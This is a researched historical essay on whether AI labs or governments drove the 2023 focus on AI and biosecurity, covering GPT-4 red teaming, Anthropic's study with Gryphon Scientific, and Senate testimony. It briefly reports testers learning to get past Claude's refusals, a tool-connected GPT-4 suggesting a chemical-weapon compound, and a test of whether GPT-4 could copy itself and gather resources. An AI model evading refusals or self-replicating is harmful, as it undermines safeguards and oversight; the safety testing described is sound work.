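# Whether AI companies or governments led the turn to biosecurity in 2023

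## What changed in 2023 and what it would mean to have led it

Biosecurity is the prevention of deliberate misuse of biology, such as the making or release of dangerous pathogens. Before 2022 few people connected it with chatbots. By the end of 2023 the White House, the British government and leading frontier labs all treated it as one of the most serious problems that AI raised. Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, at that time chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In July of that year seven companies made non-binding safety pledges at the White House. *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), the White House document, gives biosecurity as its first example of a major risk. On 30 October President Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (2023), on AI. Its definition of the models that most need watching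 begins with those capable of "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Two days later, at a summit in England, 28 countries and the European Union declared themselves especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology in *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023).

President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the worry about biological risk has lasted. Anthropic has since said that every safety framework from a frontier lab refers to this risk. It conceded that this is not intuitive, because large language models are general-purpose and other security threats could have come first. In August 2026, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) carried a report that the White House, which had earlier cut the staff who knew the subject, was strengthening its defences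 against biological attack, and that officials increasingly feared AI would make deadly pathogens easier to create.

People argue about who led the turn to biosecurity partly because the answer affects how far to trust the priority. In October, Fortune (2023) summarised a Politico investigation of Open Philanthropy, a foundation with ties to OpenAI and Anthropic that was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Critics feared that a focus on long-term risks would distract Congress from rules that would bind the companies sooner. If officials raised biological risks themselves and the companies followed, there is much less reason for suspicion, and 2023 looks more like a year in which governments steered the industry with very little law to back them.

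### Why a chatbot might matter to biosecurity

An attacker needs materials, equipment and know-how, and a chatbot can supply only the know-how. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, its published account of the model's risks, tests and safeguards, says that information is one of several things an attacker needs, and that export controls and licences often make the physical items hard to get.

The worry is about what a chatbot does with information that is mostly already public. A search engine returns pages and leaves the reader to work out which ones matter. In *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, the Oxford biosecurity researcher Sandbrink (2023) argued that a language model can combine many sources, explain the result at a beginner's level, and raise points the beginner did not know to ask about. OpenAI got rough evidence of this from red teaming, in which people try to draw harmful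 behaviour or information out of a model. Its testers put the same questions to GPT-4 and to ordinary search engines, and finished their research faster with GPT-4, sometimes by several hours, without losing accuracy.

Some know-how is harder to pass on because nobody has written it down. Sandbrink divided this tacit knowledge into types to ask which ones a chatbot could provide. A chatbot probably can't provide the physical skill of laboratory work. But a model good enough to act as a laboratory assistant might make two other types easier to acquire: undocumented adjustments that an expert could explain if asked, and knowledge scattered across several specialties.

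In 2023 nobody knew how much uplift AI models gave, meaning how much better a person does at a harmful task with a model than with other tools such as a search engine. Measuring uplift requires a comparison group. OpenAI later ran such a study, which randomly assigned 100 people, half biologists with doctorates and half students, to use the internet alone or the internet plus GPT-4. There was much less evidence in 2023, and Sandbrink called the risks "still largely speculative". John Burden, who studies AI evaluation at Cambridge, said in Gaulkin's *What happened when WMD experts tried to make the GPT-4 AI do bad things* (2023) that research might not be an attacker's biggest obstacle, though a model could shorten it. Anthropic had spent half a year on the question with outside biologists, and its *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023) described the advantage over the internet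 as probably small but growing fairly fast. As late as December, Casagrande, the head of the consultancy that had helped with the testing, told senators in *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande, PhD, Executive Chair of Gryphon Scientific* (2023) that nobody had yet run a large enough comparison to settle the question.

Chatbots also differ from biological design tools, which are models trained on biological data to design things such as proteins. Sandbrink argued that design tools increase the worst harm a skilled group could do, while chatbots increase the number of people who could do harm. In both cases someone must still turn information into something physical, so Sandbrink favoured gene synthesis screening as a safeguard against both. Under such screening, makers of custom DNA check who is ordering and whether the sequence is dangerous.

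People who warned about "AI and biology" in 2023 did not all have the same danger in mind. In March, Jason Matheny, the head of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that does much of its work for the US government, spoke to the Senate about AI that could design pathogens worse than any in nature (written testimony in Matheny (2023), *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI*). Four months later Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned the Senate mainly about models that could fill gaps in an attacker's expertise. In his written testimony he credited Matheny with "some similar concerns", which seems about right (Amodei (2023), *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*).

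### What safety work dealt with before

Language-model safety researchers had mostly worked on other harms. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, a 2021 DeepMind paper by Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, sorted 21 risks into six areas: discrimination and toxic language, leaks of private information, misinformation, malicious use, the hazards of conversing with systems that seem human, and wider effects on jobs and the environment. Malicious use covered disinformation, fraud, surveillance and harmful computer code, and the viruses mentioned in the paper's summary are computer viruses. The paper deliberately left out risks that depended on abilities several years away, so although its list is good evidence of what safety teams were working on in 2021, it is weak evidence of what they privately feared.

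The older concerns remained. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 covers twelve kinds of risk, and weapons come fifth, after made-up facts, harmful content, bias and disinformation. Burden found it striking that the card mentioned weapons at all. He told Gaulkin that policy papers had discussed such dangers as future ones, but he could not recall a developer devoting whole paragraphs to what its own model could do.

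### The main events, August 2022 to November 2023

Most of the dates are firm because those involved published something or spoke in public, but not all of them concern AI and biology together. When Matheny (2023) addressed the House intelligence committee, in *RAND President and CEO Presenting to House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence*, he treated synthetic biology and AI as separate threats. He connected them eight days later in the Senate. In *UK Biological Security Strategy 2023*, Dowden (2023), Britain's deputy prime minister, announced a new strategy against biological threats without mentioning AI. One date comes from journalists. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Made Bioweapons Are Washington's Latest Security Obsession* (2024) opens with Casagrande carrying a box of test tubes into a White House briefing, and Bloomberg's podcast *The Threat of AI-Made Bioweapons* dates that visit to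 April 2023.

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | OpenAI finishes training GPT-4 and starts recruiting outside experts to test it | OpenAI |
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | Gaulkin |
| February 2023 | Gryphon Scientific, Casagrande's consultancy, starts work with AI developers | Casagrande |
| 28 February 2023 | Matheny warns a House committee about synthetic biology and about AI | Matheny |
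| 8 March 2023 | Matheny warns a Senate committee that AI could help design biological weapons | Matheny |
| March 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4 with a system card that covers weapons | Gaulkin |
| April 2023 | Casagrande briefs officials next to the White House | Bloomberg |
| May 2023 | President Biden and Vice President Harris meet the heads of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI | White House |
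| 12 June 2023 | The British government publishes its Biological Security Strategy | Dowden |
| 21 July 2023 | Seven companies make the voluntary commitments | White House |
| 25 July 2023 | Amodei tells a Senate subcommittee that the biological risk is two to three years away | Amodei |
| 26 July 2023 | Anthropic publishes an outline of its biology study | Anthropic |
| 30 October 2023 | President Biden signs Executive Order 14110 | Federal Register |
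| 1–2 November 2023 | Governments at the Bletchley summit issue their declaration | UK government |

### Three views of who led

One view is that the companies led, because they found the hazard in their own models and took it to officials. Another is that governments led, because they had feared biological weapons long before chatbots existed and used their authority to make the companies take the danger seriously. The third is that outside advisers led, because the biosecurity scientists, consultancies, think tanks and funders who worked with both sides persuaded both of them.

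Two accounts of the same event can support different views of who led without either being obviously false. In July 2023 the White House announced that it had "secured" the voluntary commitments. Five days later Anthropic wrote that it had been pleased to "advocate for and join in" them.

The people involved do not fit neatly into three camps. According to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026), Matheny held senior White House posts from March 2021 to June 2022, before he spoke to Congress as an outsider. Dustin Moskovitz, the main funder of Open Philanthropy, was also an early investor in Anthropic. As the Examiner fairly cautions, donors often support people who already agree with them, so the money does not show who dictated what. Anthropic approached Casagrande's firm, which began working with AI developers about two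 months before he briefed officials. Whether that briefing counts as leadership by Anthropic, whose request began the work, or by Casagrande, who gave it, depends on what one means by leading.

### Four senses of "led"

In the simplest sense, whoever acted first led the turn, but the answer depends on what counts as an act. If recruiting testers counts, OpenAI comes first, although biology was only one of many fields covered by the people it sought from August 2022 onwards, which ranged from fairness and law to nuclear risk. If only a public warning to Congress linking AI to biological weapons counts, Matheny comes more than four months before Amodei. The public record also favours those who publish. OpenAI's recruiting is known because the company wrote about it about seven months later, while an official who raised the same fear in a classified meeting in 2022 would have left no public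 record.

Persuading others is a different achievement, and the people who were persuaded are better witnesses to it than the person who claims to have persuaded them. Amodei told senators that officials whom Anthropic had briefed found its results disquieting. This is his account of their reaction, and the officials may not have changed any policy as a result.

Writing the official text could also count as leading. A letter to RAND published by the Senate Commerce Committee alleges, drawing on Politico's reporting, that RAND staff gave the White House substantial drafts for the executive order. A RAND spokesperson had mentioned only initial recommendations for some provisions. Even if RAND did provide substantial drafts, its staff may have been putting into words what officials had already decided to do.

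The hardest claim to establish is that a party caused a change that would not otherwise have happened. The test is to imagine events without that party. The difference may be a matter of degree, since the same pledges might have come some months later, or biology might have ranked lower in them. The test can also give a strange answer. If two parties were each pushing hard enough to get the result alone, removing either one changes nothing, so by this test neither made the difference.

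Acting first, persuading others, writing the rule and changing the outcome are different ways to lead, as an invented case shows. A factory spills solvent into a river in December. In January a dairy downstream finds traces in its well and fits a filter, but tells nobody. In March a chemist alarms the town council by showing it a jar of the water. A lawyer drafts a by-law that limits solvent in wells, and the council passes it in June. In July the state imposes the same limit everywhere, as it had planned to do since the week of the spill. The dairy acted first, the chemist persuaded the council and the lawyer wrote the text, but together they brought the rule forward by only a month.

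The dairy was two months ahead of the chemist but did not influence her; both were reacting to the spill. ChatGPT's release in November 2022 could have worked in the same way, since company staff, officials and biosecurity scientists all saw it at once and could each have worried about it independently. Showing that the earlier party influenced the later one requires evidence beyond the dates, such as a meeting, a document that changed hands, or someone's testimony that they changed their mind and why.

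Dates are better at ruling claims out than at proving them. The commitments of July 2023 cannot have caused the tests that OpenAI ran on GPT-4 before its release in March. However, a company may also act early because it expects the government to ask, so government influence can't be ruled out by dates alone.

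## OpenAI's weapons tests of GPT-4 before its release

In August 2022, three months before ChatGPT came out, OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to look for risks in GPT-4. More than 50 had taken part by the model's release on 14 March 2023. OpenAI had approached people in thirteen main fields, three of them directly relevant to weapons: chemistry, nuclear risk and biorisk, meaning the risk of serious harm from biology. This recruitment is the earliest good evidence for the view that companies led the turn to biosecurity.

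OpenAI began recruiting testers in August, but it did not publish when the biology experts joined or ran their tests, so it is certain only that those tests came before the release. Paul Röttger, who tested GPT-4 for hate speech and similar content, did not hear from the company until the autumn, according to the technology news site Sifted.

### How the testing worked

The testers worked with several versions of GPT-4. After its first stage of training, a language model only predicts the next word of a text, and the testers found GPT-4 hard to probe in that state. OpenAI therefore gave them an early version that followed instructions but had minimal safeguards, and then versions with some of the safeguards in place. OpenAI often described the early version when it wrote about the dangers, because that version showed what the model could do with so few of them.

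OpenAI tested GPT-4 in rounds. It started with a guess about which areas were riskiest, had people probe them, and changed the list as results came in. It tested again each time it added a layer of safeguards. The main safeguard was further training in when to refuse. Staff wrote a rubric, and a copy of GPT-4 used it to sort the model's answers into types, such as a proper refusal, an evasive one or a harmful reply. Training then rewarded the model for refusing requests OpenAI knew to be harmful and for answering those it knew to be safe. Some of the training prompts came from the testers, so a question that got a dangerous answer in one round could help teach the model to refuse in the next. Röttger, who tested the model from outside OpenAI, reported bad answers, and after OpenAI fixed the problem he tried again. OpenAI's staff ran their own adversarial tests on the launch version on 10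 March, four days before the release.

These measures changed GPT-4's answers much more than the information it had learned. OpenAI described removing erotic content and, where feasible, personal information from the training text, but did not mention removing anything about weapons. It conceded that the ability to produce harmful content remained "latent" in the model, and that users could still find ways around the refusals. It reported that GPT-4 was 82% less likely overall than its predecessor, GPT-3.5, to answer forbidden requests, but gave no separate figure for requests about weapons.

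It was not a large exercise. Madhumita Murgia of the Financial Times interviewed more than a dozen of the testers. They had each spent between 10 and 40 hours on the model, as Murgia (2023), in *OpenAI's red team*, reported, and OpenAI had paid most of them about $100 an hour. If those terms were typical, the fees for 50 people came to somewhere between $50,000 and $200,000. Nathan Labenz, another of the testers, put OpenAI's revenue for 2022 at $25 million to $30 million in an interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours. A company could spend that much on outside testers as a precaution, without being very worried about any one thing they were testing for. (OpenAI's own staff spent much more time on safety: six months of research, risk assessment and revision before the launch.)

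Not every tester came in as a specialist. Labenz, the founder of a video-editing software company, got access through a customer preview programme because OpenAI had found his company's feedback useful.

### What the testers found about weapons

OpenAI credited the tests on weapons and national security to Sarah Shoker, a researcher who, Lawfare notes, has led OpenAI's Geopolitics Team. Her group wanted to know whether GPT-4 could supply the information needed to develop, acquire or disperse nuclear, radiological, biological or chemical weapons.

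OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 could not by itself enable someone to make a weapon, but that it could change what information was available to an attacker. Individuals and small groups with no scientific training had the most to gain, since the model could find obscure public material and explain it in terms a beginner would understand. It could also give useful criticism of a user's plans. But its answers were often too vague to use, impractical, or wrong in ways that would have delayed an attacker, and long answers were more likely to contain errors. The testers could not get it to design new biochemical substances. They assessed only what the model could do, not how likely anyone was to use it for a weapon.

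Very little of this is about biology. OpenAI reported on all four kinds of weapon together, and only one sentence of the findings specifically concerns pathogens. On Twitter, Shoker explained the lack of detail by saying that she wanted to inform well-meaning readers "without informing bad actors", as Gaulkin quoted her. That is a good reason to leave out details, but it also means that outsiders can't check how thorough the biology tests were.

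The finding that drew the most attention, that GPT-4 sometimes saved testers hours compared with a search engine, is less certain than it looks. Gaulkin wrote that there had been no rigorous test of speed, which is consistent with the finding if the comparison was informal, as it seems to have been. The expert testers picked the questions themselves and may well have picked the kind that chatbots are good at. OpenAI did not publish how many questions there were, how many people tried them or how long each one took. It could not point to a controlled study of its own until after the 2023 executive order.

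### The testers' own verdicts

Andrew White, a chemical engineer, was the most alarmed of the testers. His job was to "try and make it do something bad", according to the University of Rochester's *GPT-4 Is Here* (2023). He told Murgia that after he connected GPT-4 to outside sources such as scientific papers, he got it to suggest a new compound that could act as a chemical weapon. He expected the model to make chemistry faster and more accurate for everyone, including people with bad intentions, and said this risk already existed.

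This seems to contradict OpenAI's report that testers could not make GPT-4 design new substances. The most likely explanation is the outside sources. Elsewhere in the system card, OpenAI described a tester who linked GPT-4 to a literature search and several chemistry tools and had it propose alternatives to a harmless leukaemia drug. The company warned that the same steps might work for dangerous compounds. It did not name the tester, but the set-up closely resembles White's. If the tester was White, he was alarmed by GPT-4 with tools, while OpenAI's milder conclusion about weapons was mostly about GPT-4 without them.

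Lauren Kahn, who studied the risk of accidental wars at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, took the opposite view. She spent about ten hours on GPT-4, mostly on the version without safeguards, looking for anything that made it much more dangerous than Google. "I didn't think it was that scary," she told Gaulkin, though she found the step-by-step detail of the answers slightly new. Two weeks later, in Murgia's article, she sounded more impressed, saying she had not expected such detailed instructions when she asked about cyberattacks on military systems. She and other security testers found that the answers became considerably safer over the months.

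White and Kahn disagree less than their quotations suggest, because they tested different things. Neither tested biology. None of the 14 testers whose fields Murgia listed was a biosecurity specialist. The weapons expertise Gaulkin found among the other testers was in chemical weapons and the verification of nuclear warheads. OpenAI thanked about 40 testers by name but did not give their fields. The only evidence of what happened when a biosecurity expert tested GPT-4 is therefore what OpenAI chose to publish.

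### Whether anyone asked OpenAI to do it

There is no sign that an official asked for the tests. OpenAI mentioned no such request in the system card, and neither did the testers who spoke to Gaulkin and Murgia. This is weak evidence that no official asked, since OpenAI would probably have left a private request from the White House out of the system card.

OpenAI's usual practice is somewhat better evidence. Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) explained in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* that internal teams generally make the first choice of areas to test, because they know the model and see the early results, and that outside experts then refine or expand the list. OpenAI had also brought in outside testers for DALL-E 2, its image generator, earlier in 2022, so it did not need a government to suggest the idea for GPT-4.

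In June 2026, the Trump administration asked OpenAI to limit the release of a new model. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance. This is only weak evidence that the government was hands-off in 2022, because asking for some tests is a much smaller request than asking a company to hold back a product, and an official could have asked for tests without anyone reporting it.

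### Why biology was on the list

If OpenAI made the choice itself, its reasons for choosing biology are still unclear. It said it selected fields mainly because of risks already observed in AI systems and growing user interest in certain subjects. For the observed risks, it cited a study of models that write computer code and the DeepMind survey by Weidinger and colleagues, which did not include biological weapons among the malicious uses it listed.

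OpenAI's earlier publications do not seem to explain the choice either. At the end of the card, the company listed its previous work on the effects of language models under the headings of disinformation, misuse, education, and the economy and labour market. If it had warned the public about biological misuse before 2023, it would probably have mentioned the warning there.

OpenAI said it had picked experts for their research or experience in the risk areas, and that most had ties to Western, English-speaking countries. It thought this approach had probably favoured the risks that were "top of mind in academic communities and at AI firms". Biology may therefore have been on the list because biosecurity researchers were already worried about AI and OpenAI's staff knew them or had read their work. If so, OpenAI was early to test for the danger but not the first to think of it. OpenAI did not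 mention officials when it explained how it found its experts, which is slight evidence against the view that governments led.

The rest of the card also mentions some of those researchers. It cites a 2022 paper with Sandbrink as first author, although the paper was about managing risky technologies in general. OpenAI also thanked Jason Matheny, among others, for comments on drafts.

Matheny warned the Senate about AI and biological weapons only six days before OpenAI published the card. These are two of the earliest prominent warnings on the subject, and they appear to come separately from a company and an outside adviser. But Matheny had read the company's draft, so we can't safely treat the two as independent when judging who moved first. He may have pressed OpenAI to say more about weapons, or the draft may have given him something to tell the Senate. His comments may also have been about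 something else, since OpenAI did not record what he said or when.

Governments played a smaller part, as a source of terminology. OpenAI took its definition of proliferation from NATO and its definition of "dual-use" from the US Department of Commerce. Gaulkin suspected that no Silicon Valley company had quoted NATO on weapons of mass destruction when announcing a product before. According to the card's references, OpenAI's staff looked up the NATO page on 27 February and the Commerce Department page on 13 March, the day before the release. So they were still working on the weapons section that day, though this doesn't show when the tests took place.

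### How much biology mattered to OpenAI

OpenAI tested GPT-4 for weapons risks, but its system card suggests that biological weapons were not a priority. The card lists weapons fifth among twelve risks, though OpenAI said that the list was not a ranking. In its summary of findings, OpenAI highlighted the identification of private individuals, cyberattacks, advice on harmful or illegal acts, and an experiment on whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources, but did not mention biological weapons. The card also leaves biology out of its closing list of subjects on which OpenAI especially wanted more research, which includes economic effects, public participation, risky emergent behaviour and the inner workings of models.

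In November 2024, Ahmad and colleagues wrote that OpenAI had prioritised the natural sciences for GPT-4, along with cybersecurity and the model's capacity for autonomous action and power-seeking. All four had leading roles in the GPT-4 work, so they were in a position to know. But by then OpenAI had adopted its Preparedness Framework, in which CBRN weapons were one of only four tracked categories of risk, and this may have influenced how they remembered 2022. GPT-4's system card, written much closer to the events, gives a slightly different picture, in which biology looks like one of a very wide range of subjects.

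OpenAI has a stronger claim to have led on testing methods than on which risks to test for. In the card, it defined red teaming as "a structured effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities", quoting a 2020 report by OpenAI's Miles Brundage and dozens of co-authors, many from outside the company. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 defines it as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities" and, like the 2020 report, mentions dedicated "red teams". The order also told NIST, the government's standards agency, to write guidelines for such testing, and Ahmad and colleagues noted that these would draw in part on methods that OpenAI and other labs were already using.

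## Anthropic's biology study and what company leaders told Congress

Biology was one of many subjects OpenAI covered when it tested GPT-4, but Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, devoted a separate study to it. Throughout the first half of 2023, Anthropic and outside experts examined whether language models could help someone misuse biology. The company's leaders then took the results to officials and to Congress. If any company led the turn to biosecurity by persuading others, it was probably Anthropic.

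Anthropic seems to have started the study on its own initiative. Rocco Casagrande, whose consultancy Gryphon Scientific tested the models, told senators that the company "originally approached us". He said Gryphon began working with AI developers in February 2023. That was before OpenAI published its system card for GPT-4 and before Jason Matheny of RAND warned the Senate about AI-designed pathogens, so neither could have prompted the study. Anthropic could still have picked up the concern from others in private, or from its reading. In its post of 26 July, it wrote that researchers had already called for monitoring of such risks and had published evidence of them.

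Biology was also an especially good subject for a company that wanted officials to take AI risk seriously. Anthropic called the study a test project for a kind of red teaming that it meant to use on other threats to national security. It added that governments already knew this field and could work with companies on it, though it did not give this as its reason for picking biology.

### How Anthropic and Gryphon tested the models

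The experts first worked out what information would be dangerous, how someone would have to combine it, and how often a model would need to get it right. Gryphon wrote several dozen questions about the gaps in knowledge that could keep a would-be attacker from obtaining a weapon, covering the whole process. The experts used a secure interface without the monitoring that Anthropic applies to its public product. They also had to learn how to get past Claude's refusals, a skill that has little to do with biology.

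The study took more than 150 hours of expert time. Anthropic did not name the experts, but Semafor's *Why AI-assisted bioterrorism became a top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic* (2023) identified Gryphon as the firm it had hired. 150 hours is about a month of full-time work for one person, or six hours a week over six months. That is modest for what Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, would describe to the Senate as an intensive study, but it was several times the hours spent by any one of the GPT-4 testers the Financial Times interviewed.

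A language model can answer the same question differently each time, so Gryphon asked every question at least ten times. Ten tries give only a rough idea of how reliable a model is. A model that answers a question correctly one time in twenty has a 60% chance of getting all ten tries wrong, and a model that answers correctly three times in four will get all ten right in about one of every eighteen sets of ten.

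Gryphon and the developers used far more repetitions to measure how fast the models were improving. They ran versions that simulated the performance of models from several months or a year earlier, and asked more than a dozen questions 10,000 times. Casagrande did not say clearly whether he meant 10,000 times each or altogether, but either way each question had hundreds of answers or more, enough to detect fairly small differences. Marking 10,000 answers by hand, at a minute each, would take longer than the entire 150 hours. Software therefore probably did most of the marking, and Anthropic said it wanted to turn the experts' knowledge into automated tests.

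### What they found and what Casagrande inferred

The models often made mistakes or invented things. But Casagrande reported that they answered almost every question accurately at least some of the time, and a few critical ones nearly always. A member of his team who had done postdoctoral research on a dangerous virus thought the models' help with common laboratory problems was at the level of a postdoc.

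Anthropic sounded calmer, saying that expert-level answers were infrequent in most of the areas it studied, though not in all. The two accounts are compatible, because a model that answers accurately once in ten tries does so "at least sometimes" but infrequently.

This unreliability offers more protection when an attacker has to get more things right. Anthropic pointed out that doing harm often requires combining many accurate pieces of information. Take a hypothetical task with ten steps, all of which the model must get right. If it is right 80% of the time at each step, it completes the task about one time in nine. At 95%, it succeeds about six times in ten. A user who could recognise wrong answers would do better, but the worry was mainly about beginners, who often couldn't. For them, a fairly small gain in reliability could make a large difference.

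The comparison with older models mattered so much to Casagrande because they had done significantly worse. He therefore expected errors to be less of a problem in the next generation, which he thought might arrive as soon as 2024. He believed that Gryphon had done its study at an unusual moment. A year earlier he would probably have called the risk low, because the models did not understand scientific concepts, and he thought that within another year models that could give an attacker real help might already be on the market.

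The inference is reasonable, but the comparison measured past improvement, and Casagrande assumed that the improvement would continue. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who has interviewed former weapons scientists from the US and Soviet programmes, told Semafor that people tend to project new technologies forward as if their development were "linear and straightforward", and forget the difficulties their users face. Gryphon had also measured only what the models knew, not their uplift, which Gryphon and RAND tried to measure in a separate experiment. Anthropic listed a comparison with search engines among the experiments it still wanted to run. So when Anthropic began warning officials, it had good evidence that models were learning more biology but much less evidence that this would help an attacker.

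Anthropic acted on the findings anyway. It changed Claude's training to help it better tell harmful uses of biology from harmless ones, and added filters to make it harder to extract a long chain of expert answers. Both changes were in the public version by 26 July. Anthropic could hardly have built them in the five days after the White House commitments, so on this point it did not wait for official pressure. It also went back to Gryphon, which held workshops with more than 20 biosecurity experts to describe other kinds of misuse that Claude should refuse to help with.

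The study changed Casagrande's mind. He told senators that the models' abilities had left him "surprised and dismayed", and told Semafor that they were much better at science than he had expected. Anthropic was paying his firm, which gave him some reason to find its question important. But he was a biosecurity specialist before any AI company contacted him, and he is well placed to report a change in his own opinion. In his case, the company seems to have passed its concern to an outside adviser, or at least given him access to the evidence.

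### The private briefings

Amodei testified on 25 July, four days after the White House commitments, so his testimony can't have prompted them. If the study influenced the commitments, it must have been through private briefings, which are hard to date. Amodei told senators that Anthropic had "recently" briefed a number of US officials and people at private research institutes. Those briefings took place between February, when work on the study began, and the hearing, but "recently" could mean June or the week before. The day after the hearing, Anthropic wrote that it was still briefing governments and other labs, so at least some of the briefings came too late to affect the commitments.

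The warning with the clearest date is Casagrande's own, which he gave on the White House grounds in April, according to Bloomberg. It could have affected the commitments, which came three months later. But it isn't clear that he was speaking for Anthropic, since Bloomberg Law described a briefing about what AI chatbots could teach people, with ChatGPT as the example.

Amodei named none of the officials who had found the results disquieting, but Richard Blumenthal, the Democrat who chaired the hearing, described his own conversation with Amodei. According to the official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), Blumenthal said they had discussed how Anthropic tested its model for biological dangers. He also recalled, a little uncertainly, Amodei telling him that another company used graduate students for the same job. If he remembered correctly, at least one other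 lab was testing for this by the summer.

Blumenthal had no part in drafting the commitments. He praised the president for obtaining them but called them "unspecific and unenforceable". His opening remarks are still useful evidence of how the warnings affected someone who heard them. He said that people in Connecticut were already frightened of AI that might create pandemic viruses, and that the witnesses' written testimony had reinforced those fears.

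### Altman in May and Clark in July

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, raised biology in the Senate before Amodei did. He testified to the same subcommittee on 16 May, alongside Christina Montgomery of IBM and the psychologist Gary Marcus (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*). His testimony came ten weeks after Matheny's in the Senate and ten weeks before Amodei's.

Altman treated biological risk as a much smaller matter. He named voter manipulation and targeted disinformation among his greatest concerns, with an election coming the next year, according to CNN (2023). His prepared text, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (Altman, 2023), had separate sections on privacy, children's safety, accuracy, disinformation and cybersecurity. It mentioned weapons in a list of things that outside experts had tested GPT-4 for.

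Altman wanted the government to license models above some threshold of capability. When Senator Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, pressed him on which capabilities he had in mind, Altman was reluctant to answer, The Washington Times (2023) reported. He first suggested a model that could manipulate people's beliefs or behaviour, and then one that could "help create novel biological agents". He raised biology more readily with reporters after the hearing. Fox News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman speaks after congressional hearing on AI* quotes him giving AI that designs new pathogens as his first example of "scary AI", followed by AI that hacks into computers.

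So Altman had the danger in mind, but he did not present it to Congress as a finding. OpenAI's testers had failed to get new biochemical substances out of GPT-4, and his example described a future model. The danger he described was closer to Matheny's than to Amodei's. Later readers gave the remark more weight than it had at the hearing. The Belfer Center, a Harvard research institute, set it beside Amodei's forecast and President Biden's executive order, and wrote that Altman had "called for regulation" of such models, though he did so in answer to a question from Ossoff.

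Anthropic's first big public platform was the UN Security Council, where Jack Clark, one of the company's founders, spoke on 18 July, a week before the Senate hearing. Secretary-General António Guterres called the session the council's first debate on AI. According to the verbatim record, the UN Security Council's *9381st meeting* (2023), Clark warned that an AI system that helps people understand biology may also help them make biological weapons. He spent one sentence on this, as an example of misuse, and did not mention Anthropic's biology study. His main message was that governments should not leave AI to private companies and needed ways to test models, because for now the companies knew more than the officials who were supposed to oversee them. In *AI Safety and Corporate Power*, published on his own website, Clark (2023) wrote that the two issues he had wanted to impress on people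 were safety and the political power that AI was giving to companies.

Clark's speech to the UN Security Council is weak evidence that companies led. Britain held the council's presidency and had called the meeting. Guterres spoke before Clark and had already called the interaction of AI with biotechnology and other technologies deeply alarming. The speech also came only three days before the White House commitments, which left very little time for one sentence in it to change their text.

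### Amodei's testimony

Amodei grouped the risks of AI by when he expected them. Bias, privacy breaches and misinformation were already present, and the loss of control over autonomous systems was further off. He asked senators to focus on the medium-term risk that people would misuse science and engineering, especially biology. He wrote that current models could fill in some of the harder steps towards a biological weapon, "but incompletely and unreliably", and that there was a substantial risk that models would fill in all the missing steps in two to three years unless companies had put suitable safeguards in place.

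Amodei's forecast got firmer as the afternoon went on. In his opening statement he left out the condition about safeguards, and under questioning he said that the biological risks were "likely to come in 2 to 3 years". When the Republican Josh Hawley asked what Congress should do first, Amodei told him to aim for 2025 or 2026, with "maybe even some chance of 2024", and put the condition back, saying that things would go very badly if nothing restrained AI by then. The senators heard a stronger prediction than the one they had read, though people are less careful when they speak than when they write.

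Amodei called the forecast a "straightforward extrapolation" and gave some of the numbers behind it. Each year, developers used two to five times as many chips to train a model. The chips doubled in speed every one to two years, and the algorithms became about twice as efficient every year. Together, these rates multiply effective computing power by about 6 to 20 each year, or by about 30 to 8,000 over two to three years. Amodei did not explain how much more biology a model would learn from a given increase in computing power, although the forecast depended on this. The most relevant evidence he had was Gryphon's comparison with older models, which he did not mention.

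Most of his requests concerned AI in general, not biology. He wanted the government to secure the supply of chips, protect AI models from theft, and spend more on the science of testing, especially at NIST. He also wanted a law requiring new models to pass safety tests before release, with national security risks, including biology, tested first. His written requests did not include gene synthesis screening, which Sandbrink had favoured. Anthropic used biology as the most urgent reason for a general system of AI regulation, so it would be a mistake to assume that the biosecurity measures governments later adopted came from this testimony.

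Anthropic had a commercial interest in some of this. Amodei said that the openly released models of the time carried limited risk, but that openly releasing larger ones was "a very dangerous path", because a developer cannot monitor or withdraw a model that anyone can download. Rules built on that argument would have hurt Meta, which gave its models away, more than Anthropic, which didn't. But he also wrote that strict tests might slow AI development substantially, which would have hurt Anthropic too, and that the slowdown might be necessary.

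Amodei raised the biological danger with the senators, but most of them spent most of the afternoon on other subjects. The record is more mixed than the headline of Bartz's Reuters report, *US senators express bipartisan alarm about AI, focusing on biological attack*. Blumenthal mentioned the biological danger at the start and returned to it several times, but he opened the questioning by asking about the 2024 election. Amy Klobuchar asked about deepfakes and telephone scams, and Marsha Blackburn asked about privacy and country music. Hawley asked how much of Anthropic belonged to Google, and the sentence of his that Bartz quoted was a general call for safeguards.

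### What became of the forecast

Amodei's forecast of two to three years from the hearing meant July 2025 to July 2026. He also saw a small chance that his prediction would come true in 2024, but evidence from that year suggests it did not. In early 2024, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 posed "at most" a slight risk of helping someone create a biological threat, according to Semafor.

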